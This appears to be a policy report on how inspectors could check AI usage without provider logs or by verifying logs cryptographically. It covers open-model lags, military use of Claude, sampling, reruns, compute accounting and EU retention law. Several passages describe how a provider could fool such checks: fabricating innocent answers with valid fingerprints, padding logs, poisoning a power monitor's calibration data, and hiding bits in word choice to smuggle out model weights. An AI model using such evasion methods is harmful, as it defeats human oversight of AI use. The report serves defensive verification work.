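Many people use open-weight models through companies such as Fireworks and Together, which host the models and answer requests through an API. These companies are providers and may keep logs. Renting bare servers creates fewer records. The cloud company knows who paid and for how many hours, but the customer's own software handles the prompts. At $3 per GPU per hour, an eight-GPU server costs $576 a day, so someone planning a short campaign doesn't need to buy one.

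### How far behind downloadable models are

The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single capability score. It measures an open-weight model's lag by how long ago a closed model reached the same score. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, five months after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model that scored 153.5. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the gap at three months and 7 points, but the difference is too small to show that the gap is growing.

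The lag seems longer in some areas that matter to an inspector. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor.

Test scores may overstate how good open-weight models are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. A lag of only a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but it scored 51, while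 the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

By contrast, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. Whether a downloadable model can do what the rule forbids matters more to an inspector than which model is better overall, and in at least one case it probably can. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

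Models that fit on a personal computer are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a gaming GPU costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best of 6 to 12 months earlier, and warned that the real lag might be longer because developers often tune small models for particular tests. More recent scores suggest a similar lag. In Epoch's data, Qwen 3.5 35B scored 144.9 in February 2026, about 11 months after Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 144.6 in March 2025. The estimate is rough because Epoch's uncertainty range for the Qwen score is 141 to 151. Epoch also tested a hosted version of Qwen, and a copy compressed to 4 bits might do slightly worse.

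Models that run on phones are perhaps two years behind the leading models, but they are still good enough to write scam emails. Gemma 4 E4B, which Google released in April 2026, runs entirely on a phone and roughly matches GPT-4o, a leading model from May 2024, on an old and fairly easy programming test.

### How long the gap keeps an ability on the record

Suppose a closed model first becomes able to carry out a certain kind of attack in January 2027. If the current lags hold, an open-weight model on a server could do the same by about August, and one on a gaming PC by about December. Until August, anyone who wants that ability has to go through a provider or steal a model, so providers' logs could in principle cover nearly every attempt. After that, the logs cover only people who still choose a provider. Even if the lags never shrink, people will eventually be able to use every ability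 without a provider logging it.

The gap between open-weight and closed models could also close. The best closed models have improved by about 14 points a year on Epoch's index since September 2024. If they kept that pace and open-weight models improved by 18 points a year, open-weight models would make up 8 points in two years. A closed-model developer could close the gap immediately by publishing the weights of its best model, and so could someone who stole and published them. Open-weight developers can also train their models on the answers of closed ones, which is cheaper than developing the same abilities independently.

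A funding shortage could widen the gap between closed and open-weight models. Interconnects expected Chinese developers of open-weight models to have trouble raising funds, possibly before the end of 2026, and expected this to affect their models three to nine months later. A provider's log would then remain useful for longer after each advance.

### Closed government networks

Governments can install a developer's closed models on their own networks, so the gap does not limit what they can do without leaving a provider log. The American military has used Anthropic's models this way, and a missile strike on an Iranian school shows how little the developer may know about the results.

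On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American missiles hit a school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). American forces were selecting targets with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which included Claude. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that the company had no access and "we don't know exactly how these models were used". The Next Web's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026) reports that Maven used Claude and other tools to generate targets, rank them and match them with weapons. In March, The New York Times (2026) described a smaller role, in which Claude helped identify points of interest but didn't directly create targets. Neither account establishes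 what part, if any, Claude played in the choice of this target.

Amodei's statement fits the evidence in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), neither side disputes that Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model after it is installed. Anthropic's contracts forbid the military from using its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but the company has no technical means of enforcing these limits.

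Anthropic had an interest in denying that it could see how its model was used, because the government had accused it of keeping a way into the system. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier claimed enough visibility to be comfortable with every use of the model, which one of Axios' sources doubted. By April, the company was telling an appeals court that it had no visibility, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The later position is more credible, since the government stopped disputing it.

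An inspector therefore couldn't get the Minab prompts from Anthropic, even if the company cooperated fully. Anthropic's records also can't confirm Amodei's belief that a human made the final decision. The Next Web objects that Amodei couldn't know this without knowing how the military had used the model.

A record could exist even if the statement is true. The military's version of Claude includes a safeguard that records a risk score for prompts, which Anthropic can't see. Somebody on the government's side may therefore have the scores, though they might show nothing unusual about Minab, because the contract allowed analysis of foreign intelligence. The Pentagon also counts usage on GenAI.mil, its general AI platform. According to Fudan University, the Pentagon reported 1.3 million users and tens of millions of prompts in the first five months. But these counts require only metadata, and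 GenAI.mil is a different system from Maven.

The Pentagon's investigation is better evidence that relevant records exist. The New York Times reported that investigators examined whether AI models or other software were to blame. Torpey, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that officials involved in the review described a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on Palantir's technology. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The investigators may have worked from prompts, but they could also have relied on interviews and target files. Memory alone would be a poor source, because the campaign hit 13,000 targets in its first month, or more than 400 a day (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026), and few officers could remember how each one had come up.

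Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings on the Iran school strike in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon still hadn't released them in late November. The main obstacle for an outside inspector may therefore be secrecy rather than deletion.

More companies are now in Anthropic's position. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon signed agreements in May with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put AI on its classified networks. Emil Michael, a senior official, said the suppliers include open-source developers as well as companies with closed models (Breaking Defense, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* reports that OpenAI's tools will run only on classified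 cloud networks, not on edge servers, which are located near the place of use, such as on a ship. Central servers make it easier to keep one complete log, but OpenAI may still be unable to read it.

### Traces that remain

Without a provider's log, an inspector can look for evidence that someone obtained a model, had the hardware to run it, or used it.

| Trace | Who has it | What it could support | Cost to privacy |
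|---|---|---|---|
| Download records | Sites that host weights | Showing that a known suspect obtained a model | Moderate: exposes the interests of many innocent people |
| Chip purchases | Sellers, customs, cloud companies | Finding organisations that can run large models | Low for data-centre chips, high for home computers |
| Device and server logs | Owner of the machine | Reconstructing a known event | High for companies, very high for personal devices |
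| Power use | Electricity companies, data centres | Confirming that a large installation is running | Low for data centres, high for homes |

Download records are a poor way to find suspects. If 500,000 people download a model and 50 of them use it for fraud, a randomly chosen downloader has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one of the 50. The records also miss anyone who got a copy from a friend or another website. They are more useful once police have a suspect, because a download shortly before a crime can support other evidence.

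Chip purchases are easier to trace for the largest models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the price of AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each, so the GPUs for one server cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and their sale is invoiced. A register of such sales would mostly contain companies, and an inspector could use it to find out where to ask for logs. Extending the register to gaming GPUs would add millions of ordinary buyers and reveal almost nothing about how they use AI.

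Power readings can confirm that a large installation is busy. An eight-GPU server draws about 10 kilowatts, and running one all year takes about as much electricity as eight American homes. But on a power reading, a gaming PC running a model looks much like one running a game. Such weak evidence makes it hard to justify collecting detailed readings from homes, which also show when people wake up, go out and sleep.

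Misuse can also be too small for either method, or for compute accounting, to detect. At the 1,459 tokens per second that Wang, Waqas and Smith measured with a small model, a single H100 could generate about 250,000 emails of 500 tokens in a day.

Only logs on the device or server are likely to show what somebody asked. A seized laptop may contain saved chats, the model's files and the programs an agent ran, though the owner can delete them all. Searching one suspect's laptop under a warrant is intrusive but affects few other people. Requiring every personal computer to log its AI use would create a record of private thoughts that no company holds, and anyone planning a crime could install software without the logging. Requiring hospitals, banks and government agencies to log their own models would be easier to enforce, and the rule could tightly restrict access to the logged text.

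Victims may also have records. If an agent on a private server breaks into a company, the company's systems may log the connections and commands. People who receive fraudulent emails may keep them. Investigators can use these records to establish what happened and sometimes to find the server, but the records seldom show which model was involved.

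## Checking usage without reading the logs

An inspector can sometimes check a claim about conversations without reading them. Suppose an agreement forbids AI companies from helping anyone design biological weapons, and a provider says that none of last week's requests broke the rule. The provider could publish a short code, computed from the week's log, that doesn't reveal the log but would no longer match if the log were changed. The inspector could then pick records at random, and a computer that both sides trust could open them, check that they are genuine, test them against the rule and report only pass or fail. Many parts of this scheme already work, at least as research software. But the records must still exist, and providers delete many of them after 30 days or never store them.

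### Fixing the log in advance

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value called a hash, which is 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash, or to find two files with the same hash. Once a provider has given an inspector the hash of a record, it can't swap in an altered version later, because the hashes wouldn't match. Cryptographers call a hash used this way a commitment.

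Hashing may not hide short or predictable text, because anyone can hash likely guesses and compare the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates how well this attack would work on a model's output. A model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so a table of that many hashes would reveal any token hashed by itself. An attacker with one chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could recover meaningful passages of up to about seven tokens in a month.

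The usual remedy is a salt, a long random number that the provider adds to each record before hashing it and stores with the record. An attacker then has to guess the salt as well as the text, and a 128-bit salt has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. (Whether a salted hash is still personal data is a separate legal question.)

A provider with a billion records can commit to all of them with a single hash by building a Merkle tree. If there were eight records, the provider would hash each one, join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, giving four values. Repeating the pairing gives two values and then one, the root, which depends on every record. To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the provider supplies the record, its salt and three other hashes: those of record 4, of the pair 1–2 and of the group 5–8. Anyone with these can recompute the root and compare it with the published one. For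 a billion records, the proof needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, and reveals nothing about the text of the other records.

The provider could publish a new root every day. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a log that accepts additions but exposes any later change or deletion, like the public logs that help catch falsely issued website certificates.

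The inspector must draw the sample after the provider publishes the root. A provider that knew in advance which records would be drawn could log those honestly and falsify the rest. *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking models that run on other people's computers, follows this order so that nobody can adapt to the draw.

The inspector shouldn't control the draw alone either, because it could look up a particular journalist's conversations and claim they were chosen at random. The two sides can make the draw jointly without meeting. Each commits to a secret number, both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which records to open.

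### How many records to open

If a fraction *p* of the records break the rule and the inspector draws *n* of them at random, the chance of drawing at least one bad record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The term (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that none of the *n* records contains a violation. For a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation, that term has to be at most 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln (1 − *p*). If 1 per cent of the records contain violations (*p* = 0.01), the inspector needs to check 299 records.

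| Share of records that break the rule | Records to open for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 |

A sample of 299 records works about as well for a log of a trillion as for one of a million, so an inspector can check a large provider for widespread misuse by reading relatively few. Sampling is poor at finding rare misuse, however. If a fraud campaign left 60 requests in a log of a billion, an inspector who opened 299 records would have about one chance in 56,000 of finding any of them. To have a 95 per cent chance, the inspector would need to open nearly 50 million.

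The table also assumes a perfect test. If the test recognises only 80 per cent of violations, the inspector needs 373 records instead of 299, which is manageable. False alarms cause more trouble. If the test wrongly flags one clean record in a thousand, a clean sample of 299 has a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm, and a clean sample of three million would produce about 3,000. Somebody has to read the flagged records, so in practice the scheme would still require reading a very small share of the logs.

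Sampling single requests would miss misuse that is visible only across several requests. The provider could instead make each record a week of one account's traffic, and the same formula would then apply to accounts. But each sampled record would reveal much more about one customer to the trusted computer and to anyone who had to review an alarm.

If the police already have a fraudulent email, the trusted computer could search the logs for its text instead of taking a random sample. It would report only whether the text appears, but it would have to open every record from the relevant period.

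### A computer that both sides trust

The provider could open the chosen records in an enclave like the ones Apple and Meta use. It could also send them to what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides guard. The inspector's side supplies and runs the machines, so it knows the test isn't rigged. The provider controls what leaves the building. Its guards supervise the operators and check them for storage devices on the way out, and a metal enclosure can block radio signals.

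An enclave is cheaper, but both sides have to trust the chip. Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips are secure enough for agreements between rival states. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in Intel's and AMD's enclave technologies in 2024. A national regulator checking a domestic company could probably accept an enclave, but China and the United States would have good reason to insist on a trusted cluster.

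*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that checks outsourced AI work in two steps. The system first compares hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the stored data. It then repeats part of the computation inside an enclave to confirm that the operator did the work honestly. A usage inspection would also test the text against the rule, probably with a classifier.

Only the verdict should leave the cluster, ideally as a single pass or fail for the whole sample. Even a yes or no can reveal something private if the inspector can choose the question, such as whether any record mentions a certain politician. The inspector and the provider therefore have to agree on the tests before the sample is drawn. The provider can then check that the outgoing message contains only the verdict on those tests.

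### Why the computer reruns each request

A matching hash shows that a record hasn't changed since the provider committed to it, but the record may have been false from the start. Suppose a customer asked for help with a pathogen and the provider logged a request for a cake recipe instead. If the provider kept the answer to the original request in the record, rerunning the logged request would reveal the mismatch, because the model wouldn't answer a question about cake with instructions for growing a pathogen. To pass this check, the provider would also have to run the cake request and log that answer. This would take extra computing time, and the time spent on the original request would still be unaccounted for in the log.

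Even if a record is honest, rerunning the model may produce a different answer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The random choices depend on a starting number called a seed, so the provider has to record the seed.

Rounding causes a subtler problem, because it can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds up to 101. GPUs keep more digits, but the same problem occurs across billions of additions.

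The order of those additions can depend on how many requests the server handles in a batch, which changes from moment to moment. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different answers.

Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to an exact rerun and offer a remedy for each. The obstacles are random seeds, rounding order, models that send a token to different internal components depending on what else is in the batch, numbers too large for their storage format, software that rounds in different ways, and rare hardware faults. One remedy is to do the arithmetic in whole numbers, because the order of addition then normally doesn't matter. Another is to rerun entire batches.

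Rerunning a batch to check one request would mean opening other users' requests too, though this may often be unnecessary. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that the number of other requests in a batch could change a result but that their content never did. For models that behave this way, the provider can log the batch size and leave the other requests unopened.

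### How well reruns work

Some methods accept small differences and try to distinguish them from cheating. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best known. Every 32 tokens, the provider saves a fingerprint of the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, because rounding disturbs large values least. The checker reruns the text and counts how many of the 128 values differ in rough size. Honest reruns on different GPUs and software differed in at most 28 values. When someone had secretly altered the prompt, even by adding a short instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 differed. A limit of 38 separated the two groups without error.

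The fingerprint takes up only 258 bytes per 32 tokens. But Ong and colleagues expect smaller changes to a prompt or slight retraining of a model to be much harder to detect.

Karvonen and colleagues point out a more serious weakness in such fingerprints, which show that a model could have processed a text but not that the model wrote it. A provider could invent an innocent answer, run it through the model to get a valid fingerprint, and log both. An inspector could not then tell from the log what the model had told a customer.

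Karvonen and colleagues' own method, Token-DiFR, uses the recorded seed to predict each token the model should have chosen. In honest runs, more than 98 per cent of tokens match exactly, and where they don't, there are usually only two or three alternatives, so it would be hard to pass off an invented answer as the model's. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly identify a model compressed to 4 bits per parameter, while limiting false alarms to 1 per cent. Some subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. They haven't tested the method with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to save time.

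A false alarm rate of 1 per cent is too high for judging records one by one, since an honest provider could expect about three false accusations in a sample of 299. *IMMACULATE* (2026) estimates its false alarm rate at less than 1 in 100,000 requests. At that rate, it detects more than 40 per cent of requests answered by a different model, but in the worst case only 1.3 per cent of those answered by a compressed version of the correct model. If a provider cheated on every request, six checks would probably expose a different model, but exposing a compressed one could take 229. An inspector interested in how people use a model can accept this, because compression saves the provider money but doesn't hide what a customer asked.

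Cankaya avoids needing a tolerance by reproducing the calculation bit for bit. The provider has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and the batch size at each step. With these fixed, Cankaya's repeated runs gave identical results except with some compressed models, whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates several Nvidia GPUs on ordinary processors, and it matched all 71 million values in one test of a small model.

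Karvonen and colleagues consider exact reruns rarely achievable in practice. Cankaya's results seem to contradict this, mostly because the two assume different things about what the checker knows. Karvonen and colleagues want a method that works when provider and checker use different equipment, whereas Cankaya assumes a complete record of the provider's setup. An agreement could require that record, so exact reruns look like the better long-term option for an inspector. Providers would first need to start logging details such as batch size, which nobody can reconstruct afterwards.

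The checking takes little computing power. Cankaya estimates that three server processors could do the basic arithmetic for 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens each in a day, assuming a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Imitating a GPU's rounding would multiply the work by at least ten. The provider also has to bring the model's weights into the enclave or cluster, which is harder, and keep the weights of retired models for as long as an inspector may want to check their logs.

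A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs, so this step would not require opening any records. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) puts the extra computing at 1,000 to 10,000 times the original work, which is far too much for routine use.

All these error rates concern whether a record is genuine. They don't measure how often the classifier that applies the rule would miss a request about a pathogen or wrongly flag a biology student's homework.

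### Looking for records that were never logged

A Merkle tree can't reveal a request that the provider left out of it. Compute accounting is a way to look for such gaps by comparing the work recorded in the log with the work the chips could have done.

Suppose a provider has 10,000 GPUs, each able to process 2,000 tokens per second. Together they could process 1.73 trillion tokens in a day. If the log contains 1.64 trillion, about 5 per cent of the capacity is unexplained. The provider may say that the chips were idle for part of the night, and sensors on the power supply could confirm this.

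The result depends heavily on the assumed speed. If the provider has quietly improved its software so that each GPU processes 2,200 tokens per second, the unexplained share is really 14 per cent. According to Baker and colleagues, chips can run at from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of their theoretical maximum, depending on the task and the software. They suggest estimating the best realistic speed for each type of work, and helping honest providers reach it so that inefficiency doesn't look like cheating.

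A provider could also pad the log by claiming to have run the same request many times. The trusted computer can look for duplicates, since an efficient provider would have little reason to repeat a request.

A small crime would still go unnoticed, since 60 requests of 6,000 tokens each would take one GPU only three minutes.

Electrical measurements can make the accounts more precise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program trained on the current drawn during permitted work raised an alarm when the current no longer matched that pattern. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At the same rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000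 false alarms a day, so a large data centre would need a much stricter threshold for raising an alarm.

The operator could also corrupt the recording from which the program learns what is normal. Adding 90 seconds of training to about half an hour of calibration data hid one kind of covert training completely and raised no alarm. Kimpson's monitor is meant to detect hidden training, so it may not catch unlogged requests to a chatbot, which would probably draw much the same current as logged ones.

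Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable into and out of the data centre. The device would hash the data passing through and send only the hashes to the inspector. Optical splitters would let the provider check that the device sent nothing else. The inspector could later pick any hash and require the provider to produce the matching text inside a trusted facility. If an agent attacked another company over the internet, the inspector would have hashes of that traffic even if the provider never logged the session.

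This works only if the provider keeps everything the device has hashed. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs would require at most 1,260 petabytes of storage a year. This is far more than the 2.1 petabytes of input text calculated earlier for a data centre of that size, mainly because they assume that about 200 bytes of formatting surround every output token. Even so, the drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of what the data centre costs.

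The device would also miss some messages hidden in a model's choice of words. If the inspector uses approximate reruns, a provider could hide about 0.1 bits per token this way. A provider with 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity could then smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact reruns could prevent most of this hidden communication.

### Which parts exist

*ReplayAudit* (2026) already combines several of these parts in working software. The software makes salted commitments at every step, seals them all under a Merkle root, and lets an auditor choose steps to repeat. But it checks fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further, and not the answers a model gives to users.

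| Part | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Salted hashes and Merkle trees | In everyday use in other fields |
| Enclaves | In commercial use |
| Trusted clusters for rival states | Proposal |
| Rerunning requests | Research software, tested mainly on small public models |
| Classifiers that test the rule | In commercial use, with errors |
| Compute accounting | Experiments on single GPUs; proposal for whole data centres |
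| Hashing all traffic at the data centre's edge | Design, not yet built |
| Sealed storage with split keys | Components exist; proposal for usage logs |

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the verification methods they studied needed years of research and development. Methods for rerunning requests have since advanced quickly, but the shared facility in which rival states would use them still has to be built. Scher and Thiergart also point out that physical access can often replace missing technology, so inspectors who could visit a data centre wouldn't have to wait until everything in the table was ready.

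### What happens when the text is gone

After a provider deletes a record and its salt, the hash still shows that the record existed, but nobody can find out what was in it. The inspector also can't tell a routine deletion from the destruction of evidence. If a provider keeps records for 30 days and an inspector comes once a year, only about 25 of 299 records drawn from the whole year could still be opened. The chance of catching a violation that affects 1 per cent of records then falls from 95 to 22 per cent, and to zero for zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers.

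Drawing the sample sooner would help most. Baker and colleagues suggest that the provider could send hashes of its records to the inspector, who would pick a sample without seeing the text, and the provider would store only the sampled records. A provider that answered a billion requests a day could seal all the records in encrypted storage for 24 hours, let the inspector pick 300 and delete the rest. After ten days, the inspector would have 3,000 records, enough to find a violation that affects one request in a thousand.

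The choice has to be random and come after the commitment. Baker and colleagues warn that under a fixed rule, such as selecting all hashes that begin with certain digits, a provider could make tiny changes to an incriminating record until its hash no longer qualified.

A day of sealed storage would still break the usual ZDR promise. OpenAI's ZDR customers already accept its 24-hour tensor cache, so some of them might agree to sealed storage too. A bank might refuse, because sealed prompts are kept so that somebody can open them. Baker and colleagues also suggest letting customers store their own data, which would fit the customer-held logs that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in 2026. If the provider also published a root, a customer that had altered or deleted a record couldn't give the inspector the matching text.

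Another option is to run the test before deletion. An approved program in an enclave would check each request as the model answered it, then keep only the verdict, the hash and the program's version. This is the best fit for ZDR because no conversation would need to be stored after the model answered. But nobody could review a disputed verdict later or look for patterns across several requests. Checking before deletion would therefore suit a ban on help with biological weapons that both sides had defined in advance, but would be little help to the police officer who brings in a fraudulent email two months later.

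For that officer, the text has to survive, and split keys can limit who is able to read it. Suppose the key to a sealed log is 7,341. The provider picks a random number, 2,905, as its own share and gives the inspector the difference, 4,436. Neither share reveals anything about the key, but together they restore it. (Real keys are far longer, and an enclave would have to create and divide the key so that the provider never saw it whole.)

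If the key were split into only two shares, the provider could make the log unreadable by destroying its own. Secret-sharing schemes, which cryptographers have used since 1979, can divide a key into three shares, any two of which are enough to rebuild it. The provider, the inspector and a court could each hold one. The inspector and the court could open the log without the provider's help, but the inspector couldn't open it alone. To delete the log on schedule, at least two of the three would have to destroy their shares, so customers couldn't rely on the provider alone to delete it.

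Random checks for prohibited use need the text for only about a day. Investigators of a known event may need it for months, as with Australia's Medicare portal. An agreement could therefore require that all traffic be kept sealed for a short period, and that the agent sessions and flagged requests investigators are most likely to need be kept sealed for longer, with split keys.

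## Terms on which inspection could be lawful

A law could require providers to keep AI logs for inspection, but in the EU it would have to survive review by the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU). Since 2014 the Court has repeatedly rejected laws that made telecoms companies keep records about all their customers. A law that made AI providers keep everyone's prompts for months would very probably fail too. Orders to freeze particular records are much more likely to survive, and the Court has left room for some requirements that are broader than these orders but narrower than keeping everyone's records.

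### What the law would have to contain

Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR allows a company to process personal data when a legal obligation requires it. Unlike with abuse monitoring, the company doesn't have to weigh its interests against those of its users, and users have no right to object. But the obligation must come from EU or member state law, so a Californian statute, a voluntary code or a letter from an inspector wouldn't qualify.

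The law must also pursue an aim in the public interest and be proportionate to that aim. If it includes specific safeguards, the storage it requires could fall under Article 9's exception for substantial public interest, which would solve the problem of the hospital's notes.

Article 23 lets a law restrict some of the rights people have over their data, for purposes that include public security, criminal investigations and official inspections. For example, a law could let a provider delay telling a suspected fraudster that an inspector had opened the log of their account. Any such law must specify, where relevant, the purposes, the kinds of data, the storage periods and the safeguards against abuse.

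Finally, the law has to satisfy the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Suppose it required providers to keep all prompts for six months so that an inspector could check whether AI models had helped users with biological weapons. A court would ask whether the law left the essence of the right to private life intact and whether the storage could help the inspector. It would then ask whether the storage was strictly necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work about as well, and whether the benefit justified the harm. This law would probably fail on necessity, because an inspector could detect widespread violations from a small random sample of prompts drawn within a day.

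Whether a retention law is lawful may depend less on statistics showing that it works than on how it is designed. In *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026) find little or no robust quantitative evidence that keeping telecoms records works. They cite one academic study, covering 11 countries from 2000 to 2019, in which crime fell at least a year after a retention law took effect. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, nevertheless said in 2024 that it had "no doubt" such records could be of considerable importance, while admitting that nobody had shown this empirically.

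### What the Court decided about telecoms records

A 2006 EU directive required telecoms companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for six months to two years. Traffic data shows who contacted whom, when and for how long. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU Court of Justice annulled the directive because it covered people with no connection to crime, set no proper limits on police access and didn't match the retention period to the usefulness of the data. The directive also made no exception for people bound by professional secrecy, such as lawyers.

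Some countries kept similar national laws. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court held that EU law forbids them too if they require companies to keep all traffic and location data to fight crime. It allowed retention only for serious crime and only if targeted, for example at particular people or places. A court or an independent body must normally approve access before the police read the data.

Shortening the retention period doesn't make a general duty to keep data lawful. In 2022 the Court rejected a German law that required companies to keep traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep API logs for about four weeks by default, though no law requires them to.

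In the first *La Quadrature du Net* judgment (2020), the Court sorted retention duties by how much the retained data reveals and how serious the purpose is. In the second (2024), it relaxed the rules on IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* calls this a partial departure from the Court's strict approach.

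| What companies must keep | Purposes the Court has accepted |
|---|---|
| Everyone's traffic and location data | National security, during a genuine and present or foreseeable threat |
| Traffic and location data of particular people or places | Serious crime |
| Existing data that an authority orders them to freeze | Serious crime |
| Everyone's IP addresses | Serious crime, or any crime if strict separation prevents conclusions about private lives |
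| Names and addresses of account holders | Any crime |

AI providers wouldn't be exempt from these limits just because they aren't telephone companies. In the 2020 judgment, the Court also applied the ban on general retention to companies that host content online, relying on Article 23 of the GDPR.

The judgment also creates a problem for laws that would require a classifier to check every prompt before deletion. The Court said a state may order automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data only for national security, for a limited time and with human review of every match. It also required fixed criteria and ruled out self-learning models. A misuse classifier that changes only when its developer releases a new version might meet those last two requirements, but the law would still need a national security threat to justify it. If a provider chooses to run the same classifier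 for its own abuse monitoring, the ordinary GDPR rules apply because no state has ordered the analysis.

France is an example of how governments can stretch the national security exception. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, French prosecutors have affirmed a continuous threat since 1994, and the government relies on that threat to justify general data retention. Lawyers still disagree about whether this practice is legal, and a permanent AI inspection scheme would need a similar series of renewals.

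### Where new EU plans stand

The EU has had no common retention law since 2014. The European Commission planned to publish an assessment of a new one in early 2026. It had not done so by July, when *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) described the new law's prospects as more uncertain because at least one influential member state had reservations.

*Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025) reports that an expert group set up by the Commission recommended rules for service providers "of any kind" that could supply electronic evidence. Read literally, this includes AI companies. The EDPB warned that such a broad duty could amount to mass surveillance. Microsoft wants any duty limited to basic subscriber information and traffic data that companies already store. The expert group asked only for metadata, so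 even its broad proposal wouldn't give an inspector any prompts.

A case pending at the CJEU may give lawmakers more freedom. Belgium requires telecoms companies to keep data to combat fraud, misuse of networks and security breaches, purposes close to those of AI abuse monitoring. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, said in September that general retention could be lawful for such purposes if companies kept different kinds of data in separate stores that nobody could combine. According to the CJEU's press release *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he still found the Belgian law disproportionate, partly because it let companies decide what to keep and for how long. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, but if they agree, an AI law that required providers to keep "appropriate" logs would be too vague.

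The German government isn't waiting for the EU and wants to require internet access companies to keep IP addresses for three months, with a separate procedure for freezing other data. Experts disagreed sharply about the bill at a hearing on 7 October, according to the Bundestag's *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026). By mid-November, Chaos Computer Club Cologne's *OpenChaos am 03. Dezember* (2026) described the bill as close to adoption. In *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026), the Piratenpartei urged parliament to reject the duty to store addresses and rely on freezing instead.

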